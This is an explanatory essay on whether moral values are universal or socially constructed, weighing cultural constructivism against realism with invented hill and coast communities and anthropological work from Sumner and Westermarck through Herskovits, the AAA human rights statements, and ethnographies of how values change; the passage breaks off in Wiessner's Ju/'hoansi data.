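# Are moral values universal or made by societies? Cultural constructivism and the evidence of anthropology

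## What does it mean to say that moral values are made by societies?

Cultural constructivism is the view that moral values exist, and have authority over people, only through the practices, stories and agreements of social groups. Its main rival is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what any person or group thinks or feels about them. Epstein (2025), in *Social Ontology*, dates the dispute to before Socrates, when Protagoras, Antiphon and others argued over whether justice and ethics came from nature, from human agreement or from an agreement among the gods. Philosophers now treat the dispute as part of metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and what could make them true. Anthropologists supply much of the evidence about what different peoples value, and they typically regard ethical talk as a cultural product, as Edwards observes in *Rationality,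 Culture, and the Construction of “Ethical Discourse”*.

Two invented communities will help to fix the terms. In the first, high in the hills, a household must shelter any stranger who comes to the door. It offers food and a place by the fire before it asks any questions, and a household that refuses loses its good name. The villages lie a day's walk apart, and a winter night outdoors can kill. In the second community, on the coast, people recognise no such duty. A family there may take a stranger in if it likes, and the neighbours may think it kind, but nobody blames a family that keeps its door shut. The coast has a busy harbour and several inns. (An outsider, in either place, is anyone who does not count as a member of the community, including the pedlar who comes through every spring. A stranger is an outsider whom the household does not know personally.)

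Suppose a traveller knocks at a door on the coast on a cold night when the inns are full, and the family sends her away. The hill people would say the family did wrong, and the coast people would disagree. Whether one side, both or neither is right depends on what sort of thing a duty to shelter strangers is.

### Causing a belief and making a duty

A hill farmer thinks she must open the door to strangers partly because of how she was raised. She heard stories about gods dressed as beggars, saw her mother get up at midnight to let someone in, and heard what the village said about the family that did not. This is causal construction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008) defines as one thing bringing another into existence, keeping it there or controlling the properties typical of its kind. Hardly anyone doubts that societies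 do this to moral beliefs. The philosopher Jesse Prinz's claim in *Morality is a Culturally Conditioned Response* that the source of our moral inclinations is merely cultural is contentious because it rules out any other source.

Constitutive construction is a stronger relation, in which a thing consists at least partly in what people do and think and could not exist without them. The usual example is money, which the philosopher John Searle discussed in *The Construction of Social Reality*. *To know for a fact* (1995), a review of that book in Times Higher Education, explains that the notes in a reader's pocket are money only because people accept them as money, not because of any physical property. Their value is still not a matter of private opinion, since someone who decides that banknotes are worthless can still buy lunch with them.

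Ownership seems to work in a similar way. Epstein takes this example from Samuel von Pufendorf, who argued in 1672 that property proceeds from tacit agreement. Agreements differ between societies, so the conditions for owning something differ too. An animal caught on another person's land belongs to whoever caught it in some societies and to the landowner in others. Pufendorf called this an account of the "origin" of property, but Epstein reads it as a theory of what property is, not of how it began historically. Courts sometimes have to reason this way. In the *Mabo* case of 1992, the High Court of Australia considered whether the Meriam people could hold title to land on Mer Island. It looked at their buildings, their named villages and their customs about who was to live where. The court treated those customs as part of what gave the islanders title, and not just as evidence that they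 believed they had it.

Cultural constructivism makes the same kind of claim about the duty to shelter strangers. On this view, the hill people's duty consists in what they expect of one another, what they praise and punish, and the stories they tell about it, and it would not exist without these things.

The causal claim does not entail this. Without schools, few people would believe that 17 is a prime number, but 17's being prime does not consist in anything that schools do. Tilley (2000), in *Cultural Relativism*, applies the point to morality, arguing that people's absorbing their moral beliefs from their culture does not settle whether those beliefs are valid. The entailment fails even where society causes the thing itself and not only a belief about it. Watchmakers need the concept of a watch to make one. Still, as the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, it is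 possible, however unlikely, that an object with all the workings of a watch had always been lying on a heath. By contrast, part of being a cocktail party, on Searle's account, is that people think it is one, so there could be no cocktail parties in a world where nobody had the idea.

It helps, then, to distinguish the farmer's belief that she must open the door from the practice of opening doors, and both from the duty itself. An anthropologist may be able to show that hill society causes the belief and sustains the practice. A realist can accept this and add that the hill people have recognized a real duty.

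The comparison with money is weak because anyone who understands money can easily see that it rests on acceptance, while the hill people may understand their duty differently. They may think that a god commands it, or that it would bind them even if everyone forgot it. If so, the constructivist cannot appeal to what the word "duty" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls things that social practices produce without anyone acknowledging it "covert constructions", and it includes a possible way to defend claims that such things exist, modelled on water. People referred to water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H2O. "Duty" might likewise refer to a social practice even though the people who use the word think it refers to something else. Philosophers disagree about whether that model applies to social things, and the constructivist needs either it or a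 substitute.

Miller raises a different objection to the comparison in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*. Miller argues that if rights and duties exist only by collective acceptance, the notions of a right and a duty lose their force. For example, the traveller on the coast would then have a claim to shelter only if the people there had already agreed to recognise one.

### Values that everyone holds and values that bind everyone

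A value is universally held if every society accepts it, and universally valid if it binds everyone, whether or not they accept it. The two are easy to confuse because "morality" has two uses in English. Tilley notes that when people speak of the morality of the Dinka, they mean the precepts that the Dinka accept, but when they say that morality forbids cruelty, they mean that valid principles forbid it. Anthropologists have mostly used the word in the first sense. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, the French sociologist Émile Durkheim influenced most of the discipline to some degree in the twentieth century, and those he influenced took morality to be the rules of conduct that a society enforces.

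Suppose that the coast people and every other society took up the hill duty. The duty would then be universally held, but it would not follow that it binds a family that later drops it. Or suppose that the duty died out even in the hills. A realist could consistently maintain that it still bound everybody and that everybody had stopped noticing. Fieldwork can show that a value is universally held, but it takes a further argument to conclude that the value is therefore valid, or that a value is not valid because people disagree about it.

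### Descriptive, metaethical and methodological relativism

Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that societies differ deeply and widely in their moral values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) adds that these disagreements are much more significant than any agreements. One difference over hospitality falls far short of that, since the hill people and the coast people may agree about almost everything else. They may even agree that nobody should leave a person to freeze, and differ only because the coast usually has beds to spare.

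Metaethical relativism is the claim that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the standards of some group. A relativist would say that "a household must shelter strangers" is true relative to the hill people's standards and false relative to the coast people's, and that there is no further question about who is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally agree that metaethical relativism would not follow directly from descriptive relativism, even if the latter were true without qualification, since people might be able to settle many of their disagreements by reasoning. Cultural constructivism is a closely related but different claim, about what values consist in rather than how far their validity extends. Gilbert Harman, David Wong, J. David Velleman, David Copp and Sharon Street all tie morality in some way to agreements, societies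 or points of view, but they disagree about whether constructivism leads to relativism.

Methodological relativism is the working rule that anthropologists should understand a practice in its own setting before judging it. Tilley separates two parts of this rule. Researchers should study each custom in the light of the society's history, problems and other customs, and they should try to put their own moral convictions aside while they do so. An ethnographer, who lives among a people for a long time to describe their way of life, could follow both parts on the coast. Neither part implies anything about moral validity, so after her fieldwork she could still conclude that the family did the traveller a serious wrong.

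### Realists, error theorists and two kinds of constructivist

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates moral realism with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon even if everyone thinks otherwise, but whether it is worth $1,000 depends on us. Moral realists think some moral claims are true in the same way as the claim that the diamond is made of carbon.

Moral objectivism is the view that some moral claims are true for everyone. Realists normally accept it, but non-realists can too. Authors use these terms differently. In the entry with the diamond, "objective" means independent of us, which is the mark of realism here.

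Error theory, which J. L. Mackie defended, is the view that people try to say something true when they make moral judgements, but never succeed. An error theorist regards "the family did wrong" much as an atheist regards "God loves you". The sentence is meaningful, but nothing in the world makes it true.

Metaethical constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what follows from some standpoint or procedure. The standpoint may be that of an individual, a society or any rational agent, and whether a constructivist is also an objectivist depends on which one they choose.

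Kantian constructivists choose the standpoint of any rational agent. Immanuel Kant's test, the categorical imperative, asks whether the principle behind an action could serve as a law for everyone capable of reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), these Kantians trace moral duties to the nature of rational agency, and so take them to bind all rational beings. The family at the coast door acts on some principle, perhaps that one may refuse shelter to a person in danger whenever helping is inconvenient. If that principle fails the test, it fails for anyone who can reason, including the family, even if nobody on the coast recognises a duty to help. Kantian constructivists are therefore objectivists, although they deny that moral truths exist independently of reasoning.

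A cultural constructivist starts from what a particular society does. The nearest position in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is conventionalism, which grounds moral claims in the actual practices of groups within their own traditions. On this view, the family had no duty to shelter strangers, because the coast has no practice from which that duty could arise. Even if every society sheltered strangers, each would have the duty because of its own practice, and would lose it if the practice ended. So a cultural constructivist can believe in moral universals, meaning values that all societies hold, without being an objectivist.

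| Position | Did the coast family have a duty to the traveller? | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral realism | Yes or no, whatever either community believes | Moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion |
| Error theory | No, and a hill family would not have had one either | Nothing, because there are no moral facts |
| Kantian constructivism | Yes, if the family's principle fails the test | What reason requires of any agent |
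| Cultural constructivism | No, though a hill family would have had one | The practices of the family's own society |

### The argument for cultural constructivism

The argument has four steps.

1. Moral values vary from one society to another.
2. The variation follows ways of life and local history.
3. Social practice explains why people hold the values they do, without any need for independent moral facts.
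4. So moral values have only the authority that social practice gives them.

Step 1 is an empirical claim that ethnographies, surveys and experiments can all help to test. Their evidence is hard to interpret because observers arrive with preconceptions and people do not always live by the values they profess. Societies also contain dissenters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the debate describes critics who fault anthropologists for treating each culture as uniform. A report that "the hill people" honour strangers, for example, may leave out a long-running quarrel between hill households about whether to do so.

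To test step 2, researchers have to compare many societies, preferably over time. If scattered settlement and dangerous travel give rise to a duty of hospitality, the duty should appear among unrelated peoples who live that way. The peoples need to be unrelated because neighbours borrow customs from each other. The duty should also weaken in a valley some time after a road and an inn are built. Comparing only the hills and the coast could not show that these conditions produce the duty, since the two communities presumably differ in many ways besides the inns.

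Step 3 mixes fieldwork with philosophy. Fieldworkers can document how children learn a value and what happens to people who flout it. The claim that nothing else needs explaining is philosophical. *Realism Moral* (2014) argues that popular opinion, social pressure and convention would, it seems, produce people's moral beliefs even if there were no moral facts, so the beliefs give us no reason to suppose that such facts exist. A debunking argument similarly concludes that a belief is unjustified because what caused it had no connection with its truth. A moral conviction that spread even though every local pressure opposed it would count against step 3, at least until someone found a social explanation for it.

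The reasoning in *Realism Moral* belongs to error theorists, however, who use it to conclude that there are no moral properties. Someone who accepts the first three steps can draw that conclusion instead of accepting step 4. To rule this out, the constructivist needs the further premise that social practice is enough to give a value real authority, as acceptance is enough to turn paper into money. An error theorist will reply that practice explains why the hill people feel bound, but that they are mistaken to think they are.

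Fieldwork alone could not establish step 4, because the step goes from what causes people to hold values to what the values consist in. Philosophers have disputed a similar inference about science. The sociologist Andrew Pickering emphasised how far physicists' judgements shaped the theory of quarks, but it takes a separate argument to conclude that quarks themselves depend on physicists. The constructivist has to show that duties depend on people in the way money does and quarks do not seem to. One consideration in the constructivist's favour, also recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism, is that a realist must explain how a fact that nobody made could place demands on anyone, whereas demands that come from people's own practices and institutions are much less puzzling. The common experience of condemning a practice that one's own society accepts counts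 against constructivism. A coast dweller who knows the local custom and still thinks the family did wrong does not seem to be mistaken about the custom.

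## Why did anthropologists come to doubt universal moral standards?

Many nineteenth-century anthropologists thought that all societies develop through the same stages. Lewis Henry Morgan, for instance, called these stages savagery, barbarism and civilisation, and put his own society in the highest. On this view, moral values vary because some peoples have not yet reached the higher stages. Over the following decades, several writers rejected this theory, and some of them also rejected universal moral standards. Their reasons differed, and some were much better than others.

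### Sumner on custom

In the preface to his 1906 book *Folkways*, the American sociologist William Graham Sumner explains that he made up the word "folkways", by which he meant a group's customary ways of doing things. He called folkways "mores" when people had come to think them right and necessary to the group's welfare. According to a summary by the reference publisher EBSCO, Sumner held that folkways which have lasted and worked are their own justification. James Tufts's 1907 *Review of Folkways by William Graham Sumner* quotes Sumner's line "The tradition is its own warrant". One chapter of *Folkways* is titled "The mores can make anything right and prevent condemnation of anything".

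Sumner presented a great deal of evidence, including chapters on cannibalism and child sacrifice, that custom can lead people to accept almost anything as right. If he also meant that custom makes these practices right, his view implies that anyone who opposes slavery in a slaveholding society is mistaken until the custom changes.

In *The Mores of the Present and the Future*, Sumner also argued that we cannot rise above our mores to judge them, because we are born into them and made by them. But people can criticise one custom without rising above all of their customs. Someone who learned as a child both to deal fairly and to keep slaves may come to think that slavery is unfair. Tufts also asked what Sumner meant by saying that folkways carry the authority of the ancestral ghosts, since some passages seem to treat this authority as fear of ghosts. Fear would explain why people obey a custom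 without making the custom right.

### Westermarck on emotion and diversity

Edward Westermarck, a Finnish philosopher and sociologist, made a more careful argument. His *Ethical Relativity* (1932) traced the concepts of right and wrong to two emotions: moral approval, which is akin to gratitude, and moral disapproval, which is akin to anger. People feel these moral emotions on behalf of others as well as themselves and, so far as they know, impartially. A man who mistakes a shape in the dark for a ghost has a false belief, but his fear is neither true nor false. Westermarck thought that indignation is also neither true nor false, and concluded that no moral judgement can be objectively valid.

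Westermarck didn't think moral variety was enough to prove this. Many peoples have killed or abandoned their aged parents, but hunters who are short of food and have to keep moving face a choice that settled people don't, and the old sometimes insist on it themselves. People with the same values could therefore act differently. Beliefs make a difference too. Those who think a god demands human sacrifice may disagree with their critics about the god, not the value of life. Westermarck set aside the variety he could explain in these ways and looked at what remained.

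Much of the remaining disagreement concerned how far people's sympathy extended. Athenian law punished the intentional killing of a citizen with death, but the killing of a non-citizen only with exile. Churchgoers on the Baltic coast used to pray that God would bless their shores with many shipwrecks. But the Stoics thought of all human beings as fellow citizens. On Westermarck's account, a Stoic and an Athenian juror could know all the same facts about a foreigner and still disagree about what they owed him. Westermarck accepted that reasoning had helped extend moral rules to outsiders, but he thought the main cause was that what he called the altruistic sentiment had widened as peoples came into more peaceful contact.

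The weak point, I think a realist would say, is his assumption about truth.

Westermarck took a truth to be universal if everyone who knows all the facts recognises it, so if people still disagree when they know all the facts, there is no truth to find. A realist can reply that a juror who doesn't see that the foreigner's life matters as much as a citizen's lacks full knowledge. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick made a similar point to Westermarck in conversation, suggesting that people would agree if their moral consciousness were "sufficiently developed". Westermarck answered that this could only mean agreeing with the speaker. His complaint is fair, but it doesn't show which side is right. His case therefore depends on his theory of moral emotions, and someone who rejects that theory can accept all of his history and remain a realist.

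He also argued that goodness, unlike truth, comes in degrees. This is less persuasive, since temperature comes in degrees too, and it can still be true that one room is warmer than another.

Westermarck did not tie morality to cultures, so Tilley classes him as a subjectivist. Westermarck judged other people's conduct by his own moral feelings, not theirs. The philosopher G. E. Moore objected that, on this view, calling one morality higher than another only means that it is one's own, which is not what people mean. Stroup (1980), in *Westermarck's Ethical Relativism*, points out that Westermarck agreed with Moore about what most people mean. Much like an error theorist, he thought they were under an illusion, and he thought he could keep making moral judgements without sharing it.

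### Boas and his students

Franz Boas, who taught at Columbia University, attacked the idea that peoples could be ranked by stage of development. Scholars who ranked peoples this way assumed that similar customs have similar causes, so that a custom could show what stage a people had reached. Boas argued in an 1896 essay that the same custom can arise in quite different ways. Some peoples wear masks to hide from spirits, while others wear them to represent spirits or commemorate the dead. Without knowing a custom's history, nobody can use it to rank the peoples who share it.

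This is a good argument against the ladder, but it leaves open whether any particular custom is wrong. A doctor who stops ranking patients by overall health can still diagnose a broken leg. *Cultural Relativism 2.0* (Brown, 2008) describes Boas's own position on relativism as somewhat ambiguous and credits the full doctrine to students such as Ruth Benedict, Margaret Mead and Melville Herskovits. The doctrine appealed to intellectuals who had lost their faith in Western superiority in the First World War.

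Mead reported in 1928 that Samoan girls went through adolescence without the turmoil that Americans thought natural, and blamed the turmoil on American culture. Benedict went further in 1934, calling morality "a convenient term for socially approved habits". That definition rules out any difference between the moral rules a people accepts and the moral rules that are valid.

Herskovits came to anthropology as a graduate student, influenced by Boas and Alexander Goldenweiser, according to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024). He reasoned that people judge by their experience and interpret it through what he called enculturation, the process of absorbing a culture. He concluded that no single value system could serve to judge the rest.

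Another of Boas's students, Robert Lowie, thought that a social scientist who lamented the depravity of cannibals would be as out of date as a physicist who praised God's benevolence in a chapter on gravity. This is sensible as methodological relativism, but it leaves open whether cannibals deserve blame.

### The 1947 Statement on Human Rights

In 1947 a United Nations commission under Eleanor Roosevelt was working on what became the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Herskovits wrote the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) in response. It appeared under the name of the association's executive board, although, as Englund (2016), in *Human rights*, notes, the members never voted on it. Herskovits wanted to know how a declaration could apply to all human beings without just stating the values of Western Europe and America. His opening argument runs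 roughly as follows:

1. People acquire their values, and even their hopes, from the customs of the group they grow up in.
2. So a person's personality can develop only in terms of the culture of that group.
3. Everyone has a right to develop their personality to the full.
4. So respect for individuals requires respect for their cultures.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual, and anthropologists had plenty of evidence for premise 1. Premise 3 is a moral claim about everyone. Herskovits took it from the purpose of the planned declaration, which he thought had to stress this right. Because his argument relies on a universal moral standard, it can't show that there are none.

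The word "respect" is also a problem. Herskovits was thinking of colonised peoples whose rulers called their way of life inferior and had the power to enforce that judgement. One can condemn those rulers and still think that some of the customs they despised did harm. For a girl whose family marries her off against her will, custom may be the main obstacle to developing her personality.

Herskovits next claimed that respect for cultural differences is "validated" by the scientific fact that nobody has discovered a technique for evaluating cultures. He drew a moral conclusion directly from a fact about methods. If science can't rank cultures, it can't show that they are equal either, and someone who despises foreigners could cite the same fact to defend himself. Herskovits needed a further premise, perhaps that nobody should impose values on others without being able to prove them superior.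 Many people would accept that, but it is a moral principle that anthropologists did not discover through fieldwork.

Herskovits also argued that values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration based on one culture's moral code would be less applicable to mankind as a whole. This is a reasonable prediction if "applicable" means "likely to persuade". He warned that a declaration like those of the eighteenth century would not convince Indonesians, Africans, Indians or the Chinese. But the declaration's origin in one culture doesn't settle whether they would be morally bound by it.

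Finally, he proposed his own worldwide standard, that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom". He had earlier pointed out that slave owners helped write America's founding documents, in a country where slavery was part of the recognised social order. Taken literally, his standard would have given an enslaved person there no grounds for complaint.

Julian Steward, an anthropologist at Columbia, raised cases of this kind in a reply to the American Anthropological Association. He doubted that his colleagues meant to approve of caste in India or of what he called the racial caste system of the United States. He added that young Germans had realised their personalities through the Nazi youth movement. Herskovits had left room to object to such cases, since he wrote that an appeal to "underlying cultural values" might restrain governments that oppress their citizens or conquer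 weaker peoples. Steward thought this looked like "the fatal breach in the dyke", because anthropologists who make such an appeal are choosing which of a society's values to support. Anthropologists had also always stressed how closely a culture's values are connected, so it was odd to suppose that they could keep some and remove others. Steward concluded that the statement was a value judgement however one read it, even though it denied that value judgements had any scientific basis.

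Others had doubts too. Brown notes that Ralph Linton argued in the 1940s for ethical principles abstract enough to cover the variety ethnographers had found, and that Clyde Kluckhohn rejected both extreme relativism and extreme absolutism in 1955.

Englund defends Herskovits by reading the statement as an argument about colonial history. Herskovits complained that Europeans had overlooked the "hard core of similarities between cultures". He also took the worldwide welcome for the Atlantic Charter, the Allied declaration of 1941, as evidence that very different peoples want freedom. A strict relativist would have had little reason to write either passage. The statement holds up much better as a warning that colonised peoples would distrust a list of rights drawn up by their rulers, but that warning could be right whether or not universal rights exist.

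Englund thinks the warning was proved right when Asian and African elites later refused to accept the Universal Declaration as their own. But Brown reports that Saudi Arabia found little support during the drafting when it objected that the freedom to marry and the freedom to change one's religion were Western ideas. This lack of support is only weak evidence against Herskovits, since most colonised peoples had no government of their own at the United Nations.

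### The association changes its position

In June 1999, members of the American Anthropological Association adopted a very different document, the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights*. It takes the Universal Declaration as its baseline and adds other rights, including collective ones. It commits the association to protest whenever a society denies people the chance to realise their capacity for culture. Under the declaration, people in every culture may live as they choose only so long as they do not diminish the same capacity in others.

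The American Anthropological Association later explained the change in its *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*. The end of the Cold War had made human rights much more prominent in international politics, and anthropologists had begun to combine research with activism, especially on behalf of indigenous peoples. These reasons explain why the association wanted a new position, but they are not evidence that the old one was false.

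The 1999 declaration also repeats a mistake from 1947 by drawing a moral conclusion from facts alone. According to its preamble, knowledge of human cultures "entails an ethical commitment" to equal opportunity for cultures and persons. The Minding the Campus opinion piece *Anthropology, Human Rights, and Hume's Guillotine* objects that an "ought" cannot be deduced from an "is", as the philosopher David Hume warned. The objection is correct about deduction, but the association could meet it by stating the moral premise its argument needs.

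In 2013, the American Anthropological Association's human rights committee discussed the need for a further declaration, according to the association's concept note *Third AAA Declaration on Human Rights* (2015). The statement that followed in 2020 describes human rights as "inherent in human existence" and holds that laws acknowledge them without creating them, which is close to moral realism. It also describes them as "dynamically negotiated", which is closer to constructivism. These descriptions are consistent if the rights are fixed and people negotiate only how to define and protect them. But that reading doesn't account for the statement's further claim that the universality of human rights is partly rooted in their "contingency and contextual relativity". The tension between universalism and relativism remains in the wording, although the association presents the document as moving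 beyond it.

### Were cultures ever separate and uniform?

By this time anthropologists had abandoned much of the view of culture behind the older relativism. In that view, each people had its own coherent set of values, which parents passed on to their children more or less intact.

Max Gluckman, a South African anthropologist, objected to treating cultures as separate. Paul Bohannan had argued that ideas of justice among the Tiv of Nigeria were so distinctive that some of their terms were best left untranslated. Gluckman had found that debt played a similar part in justice among the Barotse, in what is now Zambia, and he compared both peoples' laws with Roman and early English law. He complained that Bohannan's insistence on uniqueness hid the similarities. Gluckman also had a political reason to be wary, because South Africa's segregation policy treated people as belonging to different,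 and inferior, groups. Ernest Gellner later remarked that he knew of no anthropologist who had come home to report that a people's concepts were too alien for him to describe their land tenure.

Feminist anthropologists did most to discredit the idea that cultures are uniform. Brown singles out Gayle Rubin's 1975 essay *The Traffic in Women* and describes how scholars came to see men's and women's interests as often in conflict, even in small societies. An ethnographer who had talked mainly to senior men might have recorded their side of an argument as the values of the tribe.

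Herskovits paid more attention to cultural change than critics sometimes suggest. He wrote that a people may reject in one period what they regarded as a right in another, and he described how conquest had disrupted whole ways of life. But it is hard to treat a society with that sort of history as a self-contained source of values.

These criticisms matter because a judgement can be true relative to a culture only if the culture has a standard on the matter. Suppose half the households in the hills think the duty to shelter strangers ended when the road was built, and the other half disagree. The relativist then has no single standard to apply. She could choose the majority's view or the elders', but she would have to explain why it binds a widow who rejects it.

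The view that each people's values validate themselves needs major changes to survive this criticism. Descriptive relativism can survive in a modified form, which holds that serious disagreements occur within societies as well as between them. The criticism does not affect Westermarck's subjectivism, because he never relied on cultures having shared standards. Methodological relativism also survives, and Brown adds a practical reason for it. Fieldworkers are guests, and their hosts may not tolerate repeated expressions of dismay for long.

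### Geertz, Shweder and Brown

In a 1984 essay, Clifford Geertz called his position "anti anti-relativism". He thought that the critics of relativism exaggerated its dangers, and he wanted to rebut them without defending relativism itself. He compared this to opposing the anti-communist campaigns of the Cold War without being a communist. Tilley fairly observes that the essay adds no new arguments to those of Sumner, Benedict and Herskovits, but Geertz was not trying to supply any.

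Richard Shweder defends "universalism without uniformity". He holds that there are many genuine moral goods, such as personal freedom, loyalty and sanctity, but that no way of life can realise all of them fully, so societies may reasonably give them different weights. In a line that Brown quotes, Shweder writes, "What is moral is not anything, but it is more than one thing." This is a form of moral objectivism, since it allows that a society can go wrong. It is hard to tell, though, whether a society has merely weighted the goods differently or has neglected one.

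Brown proposes that anthropologists stop treating cultural relativism as a comprehensive theory and keep it as a rule of thumb that reminds them to pay attention to views that challenge their own. His main example is the killing of suspected sorcerers. In some remote communities without police or courts, families have believed that a sorcerer murdered their relative and would kill again, and their neighbours considered it unforgivable not to act. Given this belief, the killing looks like self-defence and the protection of kin. Brown thinks this should affect how outsiders judge the killers, but he still calls the killings murder and deplores them. He expects that few anthropologists would protest if a government suppressed such killings evenhandedly and with attention to local conditions.

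## How do stories and everyday dealings make and change values?

The older relativists mostly described values as something children absorb from their elders. That makes it hard to explain how a people's values could change, or why neighbours in one village would quarrel over them. Constructivists therefore need to explain what adults do with the values they grew up with. They usually propose that people make and remake values in ordinary talk, by telling one another what somebody did and arguing over what to call it.

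Suppose that a road now runs through the hills, with an inn beside it, and that a hill household turns away a traveller who has money for a bed. The process might go like this:

1. Someone describes the act. A neighbour tells people that the family shut its door on a stranger.
2. Someone praises it, blames it or asks for an explanation. The neighbour calls it shameful to the family's face, and they answer that they sent a customer to the inn.
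3. Other people take up one description or dispute it. An old man remembers a traveller who froze on that hillside. A cousin says that the road has changed things.
4. The version that most people end up repeating guides later cases. If the family's version wins, other households can send travellers to the inn without losing their good name.

Nobody here proposed to change the duty of hospitality, yet it now covers fewer people. Most of the change happened in the first two steps, because both descriptions fit the event but only one describes an offence. The philosopher J. David Velleman goes further and holds that even the kinds of action people can perform are socially made. The contest between descriptions need not be fair, since a rich household may get its version repeated more easily than a poor one.

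Sometimes no single version of a story prevails. In the *Introduction* to *The Anthropology of Moralities*, Heintz (2009) recounts the death of Roop Kanwar, an eighteen-year-old widow who burned with her husband's body before a large crowd in Rajasthan in 1987. Traditionalists called it a sacred act of devotion and made the place a pilgrimage site. Their opponents said that her relatives and supporters of widow-burning had pushed her to her death. The two camps used different names for what had happened, and each name implied a moral judgment.

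### Four accounts of the process

Margaret Urban Walker gives the fullest philosophical account in *Moral Understandings* (2007; first published in the 1990s). She opposes what she calls the theoretical-juridical model, in which a philosopher looks for a compact set of principles and applies them to cases much as a judge applies laws. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Ethics and Narrative Ethics* explains that in her own "expressive-collaborative" model, morality is something people do together when they assign, accept or deflect responsibilities. Nelson (1999), in *Margaret Urban Walker, Moral Understandings*, adds that these practices help protect what people care about most.

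Walker thinks people work out who is responsible for what by telling stories of identity, relationship and value. For example, what a woman owes an elderly aunt who needs looking after depends partly on whether the aunt brought her up (a story about their relationship), whether the woman has always been the one in the family who helps (a story about who she is), and how much the people around her value bringing up a child (a story about value). A cousin with a different history may owe the aunt much less. The woman's past conduct also sets precedents that bind her, because other people have come to rely on them.

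Webb Keane, an anthropologist who did fieldwork on the Indonesian island of Sumba, starts from psychology. In *Ethical Life* (2016), he calls something an ethical affordance if it gives people an opportunity to evaluate themselves or others without forcing them to, just as a chair lets people sit without making them do so. One of his main examples is the human ability to read intentions. People on Sumba tend to take a damaged gift as a sign of the giver's ill will, while a Western visitor would probably assume an accident. Keane thinks such judgements usually stay tacit until an interaction goes wrong and someone has to explain their actions. Once people have put a judgement into words, they can argue about it, and reformers can bring this about deliberately by challenging a description that everyone else takes for granted.

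In Michael Lambek's account of "ordinary ethics", evaluation is part of everyday speech and action. People judge by shared criteria, which they establish through public acts such as promises and rituals. The Tsembaga Maring of highland New Guinea, for instance, begin and end wars with rituals, so their judgment of an act of aggression depends on which ritual came last. No individual can change the criteria by thinking differently about them.

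Jarrett Zigon, who worked in Moscow, argues that morality is mostly habit. People have to think about it only in a "moral breakdown", when something disturbs the habit, such as a chance to cheat without getting caught. Breakdowns occur because institutions, public talk and ingrained habits can conflict. A person in a breakdown deliberates in order to return to acting from habit.

These writers disagree about how much thought moral life involves. For Zigon, a hill farmer who gets up at midnight and opens the door without thinking is a typical moral agent. Lambek would add that she is acting on criteria she could state if she had to. James Laidlaw, another anthropologist, makes reflection central and argues that nobody can study ethics without asking how much freedom people have to choose their way of life.

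They also disagree about who brings about change. Zigon describes a person who deliberates largely alone and wants to be comfortable again, which doesn't fit a campaigner who sets out to make other people uncomfortable. Keane and Walker account for campaigners better because they attribute change to exchanges between people. Lambek uses ritual to explain when one set of criteria replaces another, but not why a people has those criteria in the first place.

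None of the anthropologists gives a clear way to tell moral evaluations from other kinds. Veena Das, who also writes on ordinary ethics, describes Punjabi women in Old Delhi who thought it inappropriate to trouble their husbands with the day's quarrels. Their reason could be ethics, tact or prudence. This matters for constructivism because, if people settle what to wear to the office in the same way they settle whether a son may abandon his mother, a description of the process can't by itself explain why the second question seems so much more serious.

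### Dinner tables, gossip and a conversion

In *Living Narrative* (2001), Elinor Ochs and Lisa Capps studied the stories people tell in conversation, many of them at family dinners. Listeners in their recordings often help tell the story. In one dinner conversation that Ochs analysed with other colleagues, a girl complains that a classmate got only a day's detention for pulling up another girl's dress in front of some boys. Her mother sympathises. Then her little brother reveals that she has been in detention herself. The girl had used detention to measure how lightly the school treated a serious offence, and now her family can apply that measure to her. Within a few minutes they have gone through the first three steps of the process, although a single dinner can't show whether their conclusion guided anything later.

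John Haviland's *Gossip, Reputation, and Knowledge in Zinacantan* (1977) comes closer to showing how cases accumulate. Haviland brought together small groups of men in a Maya community in southern Mexico to talk about well-known local people. He found that an outsider could not have followed the gossip with only a list of the community's rules, because the rules had many exceptions and often conflicted, and the men had to decide which ones fitted the person under discussion. Haviland concluded that people learn and change their rules by applying them to their neighbours. His sessions were partly staged, and men who gossip at an anthropologist's invitation may explain themselves more than they would at home.

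Joel Robbins's *Becoming Sinners* (2004) describes a much larger change among the Urapmin, a group of a few hundred people in the mountains of Papua New Guinea. They took up charismatic Christianity during a revival in the late 1970s. In their older morality, people needed a certain wilfulness to create relationships, since somebody had to press others to plant a garden together or found a village. They admired those who balanced this wilfulness with respect for others' claims. The new religion treated wilfulness as a sin that endangered salvation. Leaders therefore had to keep acting wilfully for the sake of village life, and they confessed to it in church. Each system had its own exemplary figures, and people could look to either.

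This case doesn't fit the four steps neatly. The Urapmin lived with both standards instead of settling on a compromise, and many of them felt sinful much of the time. They also believed the Christian standard came from God, not from any negotiation of their own. Local pressures seem unable to explain why they adopted values that condemned so much of their ordinary life. Robbins does offer a social explanation. The Urapmin had once been important in the region's rituals, colonial rule had pushed them to the margins, and Christianity gave them a way to overcome the humiliation. This is plausible, but it explains why they wanted a new morality better than why they went on believing one that made them so uneasy.

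### Complaints by day and stories by night

Case studies can show that the process occurs, but not how often it occurs or succeeds. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner has some figures for the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana and Namibia, who lived mainly by hunting and gathering when she began her fieldwork. In *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (2005), she analysed notes on 308 conversations, 152 from 1974 and 156 from 1996–97. During set blocks of three or four hours, she had written down everything people talked about, trivial or serious, when more than three of them were together.

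Criticism came up in 171 of the conversations (56%) and praise in only 22 (7%). Only one included praise for generosity. Wiessner argues that praise is rare because it threatens equality, since even a thank-you implies that sharing is more than routine. Around a fifth of the criticism was joking, mockery or mime. The offender was present or within earshot in 69% of cases.

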